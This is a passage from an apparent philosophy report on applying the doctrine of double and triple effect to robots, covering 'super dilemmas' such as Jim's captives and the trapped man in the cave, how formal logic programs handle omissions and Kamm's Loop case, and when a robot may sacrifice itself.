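One objection is that the fourth step confuses the absence of wrongdoing with permission. A landslide does nothing wrong when it buries a house, but that does not make the burial permissible. If a robot cannot act for moral reasons, its push is neither permitted nor forbidden, and the moral question is what people may have it do. If someone stations a robot on the bridge to push men in front of trolleys, his plan works only if the men are hit, so he violates the means condition just as he would by pushing them himself.

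This reply is convincing when the person knows what the machine will do. But suppose a rescue service buys a robot that has learned from data to save as many lives as it can, and one day it pushes a man off a bridge, which nobody planned. The staff may have been reckless if they knew this might happen, or negligent if they should have known, but they did not intend his death. Even if they knew the robot would occasionally push someone, they could describe those deaths as side effects of buying it for its ordinary rescues. The four conditions do not settle whether a means that the machine selects counts as a means for the people who deployed it.

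Another objection denies that the wrong depends mainly on the agent. The heavy man has a complaint whatever pushes him. If he has a right not to be toppled from the bridge, as Thomson argues, designers can program the robot to respect that right without deciding whether it has intentions. They could similarly program a weapon never to kill civilians. But that rule is stricter than double effect, since it would also forbid a raid on a munitions plant that killed one civilian as a side effect. To permit that raid and forbid terror bombing, the designers would have to distinguish ways of being harmed, perhaps by checking whether the plan needs the victims to be involved. The rule would then depend on a fact about the machine's plan, although nobody would have to call that fact an intention.

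The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to delegating such decisions to robots at all, because a robot cannot make moral judgments or act for the right reasons. Similarly, we would not appoint a psychopath as a judge, even if he usually gave the correct sentence. This is a reason against letting machines decide whom to harm, but it applies to Switch as much as to Footbridge. It also has to be weighed against the number of people saved if machines cause less harm than human drivers or soldiers. Preferring more deaths so that a person could decide would be hard to justify to those who died.

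The differences between people and machines can also make the rules for machines stricter. A soldier who kills an innocent person may have an excuse, such as duress or a lack of time to find out the facts. Such excuses reduce his blame, but a weapon cannot be blamed at all, so they give its designers no reason to let it kill an innocent person. The footbridge argument includes only a reason against harming that may disappear when a machine acts, and leaves out considerations in the human agent's favour, such as these excuses, that may also disappear.

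The intentions of designers and deployers are usually easier to establish than those of an opaque system, because people can testify and leave records. But those intentions may reveal little about how the system will pursue its task. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous weapon to end a siege quickly. It bombs a residential district because it predicts that the deaths will make the defenders surrender. The commander intended no civilian deaths, so examiners who test only his intentions will find nothing wrong, even though the weapon's plan is the same as a terror bomber's. If examiners run the epidemic test before deployment and find that the weapon uses civilian deaths as a means, a commander who deploys it anyway can no longer say that he did not foresee this.

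## Super dilemmas, in which every option fails a condition

A robot that checks its options against the four conditions can act on the result only if at least one option passes all four. In this report, a "super dilemma" is a case in which every option, including doing nothing, fails at least one condition. This is a working definition, because searches of the robot-ethics literature found no published one.

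Bringsjord and Giancola's lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019) sort moral dilemmas for machines into three levels of difficulty. Level 1 cases, such as the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, are hard for the best planning software. In that dilemma, a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that costs him $200 to make. Heinz, whose wife will die without it, can raise only half the price, so he breaks in to steal it. Level 2 cases, such as the trolley problems, are hard for professional machine ethicists, though according to the slides double effect settles some of them. Level 3 cases might exasperate even the best machine ethicists. The example is a robot version of Bernard Williams's story about Jim, who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. The levels measure how hard a case is for people and programs, so a Level 3 case need not be a super dilemma.

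### Hard cases in which something passes

Roboticists often call a case a moral dilemma if every option has large good and bad effects. Switch is a dilemma in that sense, but it is not a super dilemma because turning the trolley satisfies all four conditions.

In other cases an acceptable option exists but the agent cannot tell which one it is. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes an agent who can shoot a suspected villain at a trolley switch before she kills someone. In one variant she is having a change of heart at that moment and would let the trolley pass. In another the switch has rusted solid and she cannot move it. In both, the shot would injure her and save nobody, so the right choice is to hold fire, but neither a person nor a robot could know that in time. Better sensors might detect the rusted switch, but they would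 not help in a super dilemma, where no option passes even if the agent knows everything relevant.

A shortage can also leave an agent unable to do everything it should. The RAIR Lab, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's research group, built a simulation in which a robot is obligated to give health packs to injured soldiers, but finds two of them and has only one pack. The designers wanted above all to keep it from freezing and helping neither, as Winfield's robot often had. The robot reasons about its obligations in the deontic cognitive event calculus and detects that it cannot meet them all. It then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If the solution satisfies its obligations well enough, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose one soldier.

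If each soldier will die without a whole pack, the robot faces a conflict of duties. Giving the pack to the first soldier is not wrong in itself and saves a life, and the robot does not aim at the second soldier's death or gain anything from it. The same is true of giving the pack to the second soldier. Both options meet the doctrine's conditions, so the robot only has to choose one.

### Moral dilemmas proper

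Philosophers usually reserve "moral dilemma" for a case in which the agent does wrong whatever she does. They disagree about whether any exist, because these five statements cannot all be true:

1. The agent ought to do A.
2. The agent ought to do B.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do A and she ought to do B, then she ought to do both.
5. If she ought to do something, then she can do it.

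The first, second and fourth imply that she ought to do both, and the fifth then implies that she can, which contradicts the third. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas has to give up one of the two general rules, the fourth or the fifth, and Williams gave up the fourth in a 1965 paper. Keeping both rules means saying that one of the duties gives way, which is easy to accept in the health-pack case because nobody would say that the robot wronged the second soldier by treating the first.

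A programmer has to resolve this disagreement, because if the robot's logic contains general rules and two absolute duties that conflict, the robot can derive a contradiction, and from that contradiction it can derive permission for any act.

Every option in a super dilemma fails the strict principle, but that alone does not make it a moral dilemma, in which the agent cannot avoid doing wrong. It is a moral dilemma if failing the principle always makes an option wrong. Anyone who thinks an agent can always avoid doing wrong must say either that an option can fail the principle without being wrong, as people who want to loosen the principle do, or that some option, most obviously doing nothing, passes after all.

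### A robot in Jim's place

Williams published Jim's story in 1973. Jim is a botanist who arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers him, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams did not deny that Jim should shoot, but he objected that utilitarianism makes the answer look obvious, as if it hardly mattered that Jim would be the one who killed.

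In Bringsjord and Giancola's version, the captor makes the offer to a robot, there are five prisoners, and the robot has a minute to decide. With Williams's twenty captives, suppose the robot has good reason to believe the offer, cannot overpower the soldiers, and cannot fool them with a faked shooting. If any of these assumptions is false, another option may meet every condition.

Shooting one captive fails the act condition if the robot's list of forbidden acts includes killing an innocent person. If the list describes only physical movements, such as pulling a trigger, the shot may pass. Either way, it passes the proportion condition because one person dies instead of twenty, a net gain of 19 if each life counts as one point.

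Whether the shot meets the intention condition depends on how we read that condition. On Mangan's reading, it is enough that the robot's final end is the survival of the nineteen, but in Foot's strict sense the robot also intends the killing that gets them released. The shot more clearly fails the means condition, because the killing brings about the rescue. If the robot's gun jammed and the captive lived, the captain would release nobody.

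The 2017 program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord should produce the same result for the means condition. If it deletes every statement about the chosen captive, the robot has nobody to shoot, so the program can no longer derive that the others go free.

The definition of intention by Ward and colleagues is harder to apply. Under it, the robot intends the captive's death if it would have no reason to shoot him once his death was guaranteed. But his death is already guaranteed, because the soldiers will kill everyone if the robot refuses. The robot still has a reason to shoot, since the other nineteen will go free only if it does the killing, so his death appears to be a side effect. An examiner would have to ask about a more specific result, that the captain sees the robot kill someone, rather than just the captive's death. If that result were guaranteed, the robot would have no reason to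 shoot, so it does intend the killing.

Refusing raises different problems. Nothing forbids a robot to decline an invitation to kill, unless its designers have given it a strict duty to rescue people. The captives' deaths are neither a goal nor a means in the robot's plan, so refusing passes the means condition. But twenty people die instead of one, so refusing fails the proportion condition if we judge it as we would an act. It may also fail the intention condition, which requires the robot to intend a good effect, because refusing helps none of the captives, including the one the robot would have shot, who still dies.

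### The man in the cave

Foot's story of the fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave has two versions. In one, his head is outside, so he will survive if the explorers behind him drown rather than use their dynamite. In the other, his head is inside, and the rising water will drown him too. Only the second resembles Jim's case, because waiting saves nobody. Suppose there are five explorers behind the trapped man, and a robot with them is the only one who can set off the dynamite.

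The blast kills one person instead of letting six die, so it passes the proportion condition with a net gain of 5. The act condition again depends on whether the list forbids killing an innocent person or only certain movements. The means condition is harder to apply because the robot needs the man out of the opening, but does not need him dead. If he survived the blast, the five would still escape.

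This is the problem of closeness, and the accounts of intention differ on it. On Moschella's narrow account, the robot need not intend the man's death, so the blast can pass. On Quinn's account, the robot deliberately involves the man in something that kills him, which makes the harm direct. Quinn did think that removing someone who is in the way is somewhat easier to justify than making use of someone, so the blast would be easier to justify than shooting a captive. Most people would probably agree with Foot that blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him for the distinction between them to matter.

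The formal versions also disagree. In the 2017 program, deleting every statement about the trapped man also removes the obstruction, so the five walk out. The program would presumably classify his death as a side effect and permit the blast, unless blasting was on its list of forbidden acts. The verdict of Lindner and colleagues' plan-checking method depends on how the case is modeled, as it did in Footbridge. The plan fails if one fact represents both the man's death and the clearing of the exit, but it passes the means condition if these are separate facts. The same cave may therefore be a super dilemma for one robot and not for another.

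The 2017 program counts each death at every moment from when it occurs, so it also matters that the blast kills sooner than the water would. Suppose that the blast kills the man at moment 1, that otherwise the water drowns all six people at moment 10, and that gamma, the required net benefit, is 2. By moment 11, the blast has caused a loss of 11 points and prevented a loss of 12, so the net gain of 1 is too small. By moment 12, it has caused a loss of 12 points and prevented a loss of 18, a net gain of 6. The blast would therefore be proportionate for a robot with a horizon of 12 moments but not for one with a horizon of 11.

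The table gives the verdicts for both cases, judging refusal and waiting by the same standard as any act.

| | Jim: shoot one | Jim: refuse | Cave: set off the dynamite | Cave: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act condition | fails if the list forbids killing the innocent | passes, unless there is a strict duty to rescue | fails if the list forbids killing the innocent | passes, unless there is a strict duty to rescue |
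| Proportion condition | passes: 1 death instead of 20 | fails: 20 deaths instead of 1 | passes: 1 death instead of 6 | fails: 6 deaths instead of 1 |
| Intention condition | fails if "intend" covers means | doubtful: no good effect for any captive | fails if "intend" covers means and blasting the man counts as killing him | doubtful: no good effect except a little more time |
| Means condition | fails | passes | fails if blasting the man counts as killing him | passes |

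Jim's case is the better example of a super dilemma, because under the captain's offer the killing itself is the means of saving the others. Whether the cave case is a super dilemma depends on how closely we tie the man's death to his removal.

### Whether the doctrine applies to doing nothing

Neither case is a super dilemma unless doing nothing can fail a condition, and there are good reasons to think it can. The man who lets a child drown for an inheritance does nothing, but he intends the death and uses it to get rich. If the intention and means conditions covered only acts, defenders of double effect could not use them to explain what he does wrong. The same applies to Scanlon's hospital, and a robot nurse that withheld a drug from a patient to get his organs ought to fail the test.

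Another reason not to let doing nothing pass automatically is that, for a machine, it is often unclear what counts as doing nothing. A person who stands still on a bridge is plainly not pushing anyone, but a self-driving car whose software does nothing carries on at its current speed, and Foot's tram driver will run over five men if he does nothing. Someone has to decide which behaviour is the machine's default. If the default passed automatically, the same movement could be permissible in one car and not in another because their programmers had chosen different defaults.

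Some robots also have a duty to rescue people. In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot that treats both prohibitions as absolute cannot obey the law in Jim's place. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave their simulated robot a duty to save the people on the track, which also seems to count against standing still in Footbridge. Their program never reports this because it tests only the push.

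The usual statements of the doctrine, however, concern acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it as a way to explain why an action that causes serious harm may be permissible, and Mangan's conditions say when a person may perform an act. A robot that refuses the captain's offer arguably causes no deaths, since the soldiers decide to shoot and do the shooting. This argument is weaker in the cave, where nobody else is responsible, though a defender can still say that the water kills the explorers and the robot only fails to stop it.

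A stronger argument against the possibility of super dilemmas is that an agent can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Someone sitting in a chair is not killing, stealing or lying, but may well be failing to rescue several people who need help in different places. If the strict principle rules out only acts, doing nothing is always permitted, so super dilemmas are impossible.

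Some programs encode double effect as rules that exclude actions. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes rules by Berreby and colleagues that exclude an action if it is bad in itself, if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. A robot using such rules may do anything they do not exclude, including waiting if its model treats waiting as having no effects.

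By contrast, the 2017 clauses permit an act only with proof that it has a net benefit and an intended good effect. Doing nothing starts no facts and ends none, so its net utility is zero, which is never greater than gamma. It also has no good effect for the robot to intend. Taken literally, the clauses would therefore forbid a robot to do nothing, even in an empty room. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presumably meant them for acts that cause harm, so this result should not be read as their view of inaction.

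Testing inaction exactly like an act also has an unwelcome consequence for Footbridge. Standing still fails the proportion condition because five people die instead of one, and pushing the heavy man fails the means condition. Footbridge therefore becomes a super dilemma, and so does the case of the judge who can prevent five deaths by having an innocent man executed. The same would happen whenever the doctrine forbids killing a few people to save many, provided the difference in numbers is large enough. Supporters of the doctrine believe that the bystander may stay where he is and that the judge may refuse. The test makes both choices impermissible, which contradicts the doctrine's main practical advice.

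### A weaker test for omissions

Omissions can be judged by a standard other than the number of lives lost. Foot holds that duties to aid are weaker than duties not to injure. On this view, an agent who lets someone die still needs a good enough reason, and it may be enough that he could save her only by killing an innocent person as a means. The bystander on the footbridge and the robot that refuses to shoot a captive both have this reason, but the man who lets the child drown to get its money does not, and neither does a robot that lets a child drown to keep its casing dry.

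Bringsjord and Giancola include a proof that treats omissions similarly, although it does not concern double effect. In it, a small humanoid robot dives to save a figure called Bert. The robot knows that the payoff of not diving is below a certain threshold, that the payoff of diving is above it, and that it has no obligation to dive. The program derives that diving is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and the robot dives. In their logic, then, a poor outcome from staying put does not by itself make staying put wrong. However, the programmers supplied the premise that the robot had no obligation, so the proof does not show how to decide when a robot has one.

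A programmer might try to get the same result by assigning a utility to the robot not killing anyone. In Jim's case, with each of the 20 deaths counting for one point and gamma set at 2, that utility would have to exceed 22 points for the refusal to pass. With 500 captives, it would have to exceed 502. Since the number of captives has no limit, no fixed utility can replace an absolute prohibition.

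The weaker test is the most plausible of these alternatives. People who let others die for gain fail it, the idle robot does not, and Footbridge still has an option that passes. But it implies that, strictly speaking, neither Jim's case nor the cave is a super dilemma, because in both cases one option passes the test, even though everyone dies under it.

Some people will take this as proof that the weaker test permits inaction too easily. They can point out that the bystander who stands still in Footbridge protects the heavy man, who is in no danger until somebody pushes him. By contrast, the robot that refuses to shoot protects none of the captives, and the robot that waits in the cave gives the trapped man only a few more minutes. We could therefore permit an omission that leads to deaths only if it does some good for someone, which is close to applying the intention condition and waiving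 the proportion condition. Footbridge then has an acceptable option, but Jim's case does not. A supporter of absolute prohibitions would reply that the captive has a right not to be killed by the robot, and that refusing respects this right even if it doesn't help him survive.

### What the robot would do

The table compares four ways of treating inaction, on the assumption that blasting the man in the cave counts as using his death as a means.

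| Standard for doing nothing | Footbridge | Jim | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always passes | stand still | refuse | wait |
| It needs a good enough reason, such as not killing an innocent person | stand still | refuse | wait |
| It must do some good for someone | stand still | nothing passes | nothing passes, unless a few more minutes of life are enough |
| It must pass all four conditions, as an act must | nothing passes | nothing passes | nothing passes |

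When every option fails the test, what the robot does depends on the rest of its software. If the controller waits until the test approves an action, the soldiers will shoot all twenty captives. A robot that treats inaction as permissible would behave the same way. The only difference is that this robot records its own waiting as a violation.

A robot that forces itself to choose, like the one with the single health pack, may behave very differently. Suppose it picks at random when it cannot rank its options. This is fair and harmless when two soldiers both need the pack, because either choice meets the conditions. But in Jim's place, the robot would shoot a captive about half the time. Its most serious decision would then depend on a tie-breaking rule that its designers wrote for other kinds of choices.

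The one-minute limit in Bringsjord and Giancola's version matters for the same reason. Under the 2017 clauses, the robot may shoot only if it has a proof that the death is not a means. If the theorem prover is still searching when the minute ends, the robot has no such proof and does not shoot, just as if it had decided to refuse.

Software that offers several ethical principles does not remove the problem. The HERA library lets a user choose which principle to apply, but *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) points out that this does not determine what a robot would do on its own when principles conflict. The paper also records a disagreement about how firm the principles should be. Nallur observes that in some situations every principled decision may go against human instincts, and he would let a machine break rules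 there. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, by contrast, describe double effect as including "ironclad prohibitions".

### Dilemmas that the programming creates

All of a robot's options can also fail when the situation is not especially hard. This can happen, for example, when its designers write a duty to help as a prohibition. Suppose the health-pack robot's list of forbidden acts included leaving an injured soldier untreated. Treating either soldier would then fail the act condition because the other would go untreated, and treating neither would fail it too. The dilemma would disappear if the rule were instead to treat as many soldiers as possible.

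The threshold in the proportion condition can have the same effect. If each life counts for one point, giving the pack to one soldier gains one point. If gamma is 2, as in the trolley calculations, that is not enough to justify treating either soldier, so the robot keeps the pack. The threshold makes sense for acts that harm somebody, but giving either soldier the pack would not.

The planning version by Lindner and colleagues, which adds up the values in the final state, fails in a similar way. When three people are drowning and the robot can save one without hurting anyone, the rescue plan does not pass, and neither does the empty plan, which scores even lower, at −3.

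These failures are easy to confuse with super dilemmas, because in both cases the program reports that no option passes. An engineer can check for them by asking whether any rejected option harms somebody whom the robot could have left unharmed. In the health-pack and drowning cases, none does, so the fault is in the rules or the numbers. The check is harder to apply to the shot in Jim's case. The captive would die whatever the robot did, but the robot would kill him only if it took the shot, and the engineer has to decide whether that difference counts as a harm.

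## Triple effect and self-sacrifice as looser versions

Two published versions of double effect permit acts that the strict principle forbids, whether or not the agent has an acceptable alternative. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect lets an agent rely on a harm, as long as the agent does not act in order to bring it about. A 2019 extension by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues lets an agent use a harm as a means if the harm falls only on the agent.

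### The party and the loop

Kamm set out triple effect in her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* and applied it to a case that Thomson had used against double effect. In Thomson's Loop, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and onto a track with one man on it, but this track curves back towards the five. The trolley will hit the man and stop. If he were not there, it would go round and kill the five from the other side. Turning the trolley saves the five only because it hits the man, so the act fails the means condition. Thomson still thought it permissible, and asked what difference an extra bit of track could make. She concluded that we should give up double effect, according to Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

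Kamm begins her reply with the example of a host who wants to give a party in order to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She therefore gives the party because her friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. She is counting on their feeling indebted, so it is more than a side effect, but Kamm denies that the host intends it.

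Pruss (2020), in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, states the principle in general terms. It is sometimes permissible for an agent to do something that has an intended good effect and a foreseen bad one, where the bad effect leads to a further good. The agent does not intend this further good, but it is one of her reasons for acting. In the party case, the further good is a clean house.

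Kamm's argument about Loop, as Liao reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. The trolley is about to hit the five from the front, and turning it removes that threat.
2. Turning it also creates a new threat, because the trolley will now approach the five from behind.
3. The collision with the man will remove the new threat.
4. The bystander acts because the collision will happen, since turning the trolley would otherwise be pointless. But her goal is to remove the first threat, and the collision contributes nothing to that.
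5. She therefore does not intend the collision, and triple effect permits her to turn the trolley.

The same reasoning does not excuse the push in Footbridge, where the only threat comes from the front and the heavy man's body removes it. Whoever pushes him does so in order that the trolley will hit him.

### Whether the bystander intends the collision

According to a common test, an agent intends an effect if she would not have acted without it. The party host would not have thrown the party if her friends would not feel indebted, so the test implies that she intends them to feel indebted. Kamm concludes that the test is wrong and therefore cannot show that the bystander in Loop intends the collision.

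Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intention by guaranteeing the effect instead of removing it. Their test supports Kamm about the party, because a host whose friends already felt indebted would still have to give the party to have fun. But in Loop, if the model has a separate variable for the collision, the test implies that the bystander intends the collision, so the two cases are less alike than Kamm needs them to be.

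Kamm relies instead on Bratman's account, in which an agent who intends something looks for ways to achieve it, tries again if one way fails, and avoids plans that conflict with it. The bystander in Loop notices that turning the trolley, which she must do anyway to deal with the threat from the front, will also make it hit the man, but she does not look for ways to hit him. She also does not have to try again if the trolley is going to miss him. Suppose the turned trolley were about to jump over the man, and only an extra push would make it hit him. Kamm thinks that giving the push would show an intention to hit him, but that someone who turned the trolley need not be willing to give it. Finally, after turning the trolley, the bystander could consistently try to pull the man off the track, an attempt that would conflict with an intention to hit him.

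That last plan is strange because a successful rescue kills the five. If the rescue has an even chance of working, three people die on average, compared with one if the bystander turns the trolley and leaves the man where he is, and five if she does nothing. A bystander might attempt the rescue out of respect for the man, but few people who think she is permitted to turn the trolley imagine her doing so.

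Liao objects that Kamm's use of Bratman excludes clear cases of intention. Suppose your enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts at a party, and you notice that it contains a kind he is fatally allergic to. You pass it so that he will die. You did not search for ways to kill him, and you would not try anything else if he changed his mind about the nuts, but you certainly intend his death. The example shows that intention does not require the first two parts of Kamm's test. It does not prove that the bystander intends the collision, because you want your enemy dead, while she has nothing against the man on the track.

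A more damaging objection concerns the bystander's goal. It is plausible that a host wants to have fun and cares about the cleaning only because a mess would spoil the fun, but it is much harder to believe that the bystander wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. A trolley from behind would kill them just as surely and might even arrive sooner. Liao concludes that her goal is to stop the trolley from hitting them at all, and that the collision is a means to that goal.

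Kamm uses a variant called Wagon to defend the idea that Loop involves two threats. In Wagon, the turned trolley stops on a button, which sets a wagon rolling round the loop towards the five, and the wagon stops when it hits the man. The second threat comes from a different vehicle, and Kamm considers Loop morally the same as Wagon. Liao accepts the comparison for the sake of argument but points out that it could equally suggest that the wagon only continues the original threat.

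Pruss (2022) objects that Kamm's host knows from the start that her friends will clean up, so the mess never threatens to make the party unreasonable and their help seems to have nothing to defeat. The paper then suggests that a threat to a plan may be any fact that would seem to make the plan unreasonable if considered alone. The trolley's path round the loop could count as a threat in this sense, even though the bystander knows the trolley will never reach the five. This makes the structure of Kamm's argument more coherent, but it does not answer Liao's objection, because the bystander still has no reason to care which side the trolley comes from.

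### Whether so fine a distinction can matter

Even if the bystander acts only because of the collision, and not in order to cause it, Liao doubts that this makes the act easier to justify. Suppose we invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. We want to enjoy his company, but we would not go if we expected to pay, and we foresee that he will be so pleased that he insists on paying. We do not invite him in order to get the meal paid for, yet we seem to be taking advantage of him. The bystander likewise takes advantage of the man's being on the track, and the man, unlike the friend, gets nothing out of it.

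Kamm gives two reasons why relying on someone like this does not treat him as available for our purposes. First, the party guests only clean up a mess that they make, so their help leaves the host no better off than if they had never been involved. Second, the bystander may refuse to do anything further to the man, such as giving the trolley its extra push.

The first reason does not apply to Loop. The man on the track creates no problem for anyone, and the five survive only because he is there. Liao answers the second reason by changing the restaurant case. Even if we have resolved to pick up the bill, say nothing about its size and refuse our friend's first offer, we are still counting on his money. We can accept some risk that the plan will fail and still be using him.

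In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2024) defends these cases against the objection that they are too contrived to support any conclusion. She argues that philosophers construct them like scientific experiments. A case is useful when two theories imply different verdicts about it, because our intuitive verdict then counts against one of them. This is a good defence of studying Loop but a weaker defence of triple effect, because several principles could fit the same verdict, and one that fits may still not explain why the difference matters.

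One alternative is Quinn's version of double effect, which only requires a greater benefit to justify direct harm than indirect harm. Liao suggests that Quinn could therefore admit that the bystander harms the man directly and still permit the act. But then saving five lives would presumably justify killing one person in Footbridge too, unless something else counts against the push. Kamm's argument about the tactical bomber's victims suggests that she herself does not think an agent's reasons determine what is permissible. Triple effect is therefore most useful to people who already accept double effect and want to keep it despite Loop.

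### What the 2017 program does with Loop

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present triple effect as a way to permit acts that most philosophers accept even though a harm is the means to the good. In their summary, triple effect permits such an act as long as the agent does not "explicitly" intend the harm. They say their version of double effect subsumes triple effect through the means condition. They also claim the first computational simulations of the doctrine of double effect.

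The program has no clause for acting because of an effect. Any act that passes all four clauses would also pass without the means clause, F4, which may be what "subsumes" means. But the program keeps F4, so it is at least as strict as triple effect and cannot permit anything extra. Triple effect is the weaker restriction, because its purpose is to allow more, although *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* repeats that it is the "stronger" version.

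The simulations covered only Switch and Footbridge, not Loop, and gave the same verdicts as ordinary double effect, so they provide no evidence about triple effect. Other researchers had modelled triple effect in logic programs several years earlier.

If we apply the clauses to Loop, with one point per life and a gamma (the required net benefit) of 2, turning the trolley passes the act, proportion and intention clauses, just as it does in Switch. But when the program deletes the man on the loop, the trolley comes round and kills the five, so his death counts as a means and F4 forbids turning the trolley. Removing F4 would permit turning the trolley, but it would also permit the push in Footbridge.

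A programmer could get closer to Kamm by changing F4 so that it rules out a harm only when the harm is a means to the intended good effect. The plan-checking test by Lindner and colleagues already has this form, since it checks only whether a harm is a means to one of the goals. Suppose the description of Loop has separate facts for a collision from the front and a collision from behind, and the robot intends only to prevent the first. If we delete the man, the turned trolley still does not hit the five from the front, so his death is not a means to the intended good. In Footbridge, deleting the heavy man brings back the collision from the front, so the revised clause still forbids the push. It therefore gives the same verdict as Kamm in both cases.

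The problem then shifts to the proportion clause. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the net benefit to exceed gamma even when we count only the intended good effect. But preventing a collision from the front is worth nothing to five people whom the trolley is about to kill from behind. The programmer could assign it five points anyway, but that value would be made up. If the programmer instead makes the survival of the five the intended good, the man's death is again a means to it. Liao's objection about the bystander's goal thus becomes a problem about which effect should be assigned the value.

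### Dying to save other people

As usually stated, the means condition makes no exception for the agent's own death. Suppose a kidnapper will free five hostages if a woman kills herself in front of him. Her death is the means of freeing them, so the strict principle forbids it, although many people would consider it heroic. For the same reason, the principle forbids a person from giving up her life so that surgeons can use her organs. Govindarajulu and colleagues extend double effect because it cannot account for self-sacrifice.

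That claim is too broad for some familiar examples. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade needs his body to absorb the blast, but he does not need to die, since his comrades would be just as safe if he survived. By the test from Foot's cases, his death is a side effect, and the strict principle can permit what he does. The 2017 program would instead classify his death as a means, because once it has deleted every statement about the soldier, nothing covers the grenade and the others die. The program therefore needs an exception for self-sacrifice more often than the traditional doctrine does.

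### The clauses that change

Govindarajulu and colleagues state the extended version informally and call it DDE\*. The table compares it with their own informal version of 2017.

| | 2017 version | Self-sacrifice version |
|---|---|---|
| Act | the act is not forbidden | the agent believes that the act is not forbidden |
| Proportion | the net utility exceeds gamma | the agent believes that the net utility exceeds gamma |
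| Intention | the agent intends only good effects | unchanged |
| Means | no bad effect is a means to a good one | the same, unless the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself |
| Wish | the agent would rather not have to act | unchanged |

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can stop it only by driving into its path, which would destroy the robot. Let each human death and the robot's destruction have a utility of −1, with a gamma of 2.

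1. The robot believes that nothing forbids it to drive onto the track, so the act clause is satisfied.
2. It believes that the net utility is −1 − (−5) = 4, which is greater than 2.
3. It intends that the five survive and does not intend its own destruction.
4. If we delete the robot from the description, the five die, so its destruction is a means to saving them. In the 2017 version this forbids the act.
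5. The robot knows that nobody else will come to harm. The exception applies, and the extended version permits the act.

The third step depends on how we identify intentions. In the 2017 logic, they come from the robot's duties and do not include its means. But an agent that uses its own destruction as a means also intends it under Foot's strict sense of "intend" or the definition by Ward and colleagues. The act then fails the intention clause, which the extension leaves unchanged, despite the exception to the means clause. A stricter account of intention would therefore require the same exception in both clauses.

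Because the first two clauses now concern beliefs, a robot can comply even if it is mistaken, like the one that wrongly believes a spur is empty. But the new act clause may be stricter in one respect. The 2017 program permits an act when it finds no proof that the act is forbidden. Under the 2019 paper's wording, an agent that has no belief about whether the act is forbidden does not satisfy the clause.

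The exception in the means clause applies only if the robot knows, rather than merely believes, that the harm is confined to itself. If it believes that it is alone on the track but a technician is crouching behind it, the exception does not apply, even if the mistake is reasonable. A checker therefore has to compare the robot's beliefs with the facts for this clause, but not for the first two.

The exception is also narrow, because it applies only when every bad effect falls on the robot. If flying debris will also break a bystander's arm, with a utility of −0.2, the net gain is still 3.8, and the strict principle would allow the broken arm as a side effect. But the exception no longer applies, so the five die. It would be better to test each harm separately and require only that any harm used as a means fall on the agent.

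The threshold restricts self-sacrifice too. An agent whose own death counts as one point can never give its life for just one other person, because the net utility is 0 and gamma is positive. With a gamma of 2, it has to save at least four people, or three if it is a robot whose destruction counts for only a tenth of a point. A high threshold makes sense when it protects people the agent might harm, but it is hard to justify when it stops a parent from dying for her child or a robot from wrecking itself to save a child.

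### What a robot has to sacrifice

An agent can use the exception only if it can think of itself as itself. Suppose a control screen shows that only Unit 12 will be destroyed, and the robot reading it is Unit 12 but has never learned its own number. The robot doesn't know that the harm is confined to itself. Philosophers call beliefs about oneself as oneself *de se* beliefs, and Govindarajulu and colleagues list them among the four things that a logic for this principle must express. The simplified logic in the same paper can express the other three but not *de se* beliefs, so the proof method they sketch for it cannot check the exception.

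Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues suggest in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* that moral competence requires self-consciousness, since a mouse cannot tell itself that it ought to share its cheese. They study self-consciousness in robots by giving them tests designed for people. But a robot could pass such a test and use "I" correctly, and that would not settle what "I" refers to.

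The designers have to decide what "itself" refers to before the self-sacrifice exception has a definite meaning. A person normally dies with their body, but a robot's software may survive the crash as a backup, and a hundred other machines may be running the same program. If "itself" means the robot's body, the exception covers the loss of that one machine. If it means the software, the robot might push another machine running the same program onto the track, and this would count as self-sacrifice. That would be harmless if the other machine were otherwise idle, but not if a patient were relying on it to breathe.

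It is also unclear how much the robot loses. The 2017 logic counts both human and non-human actors as agents and gives the death of any agent a utility of −1, so a programmer who describes the robot as "dead" makes its loss equal to a person's. That would be odd if the robot can be restarted the next day and loses only ten minutes of memory. If the programmer assigns the damage a utility of 0 instead, it is not a bad effect, and the robot may stop the trolley under the original clauses. For a robot that can be repaired, then, the exception may only correct for an overstated loss.

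A future machine might have interests of its own, and destroying it could then harm it. But if the machine has no interests, any loss falls on its owner or the people who need it. The loss is then not confined to the robot, so the exception, read strictly, does not apply. A sensible version of double effect would still permit the act, because it covers only grave harms, and a broken machine is not usually one.

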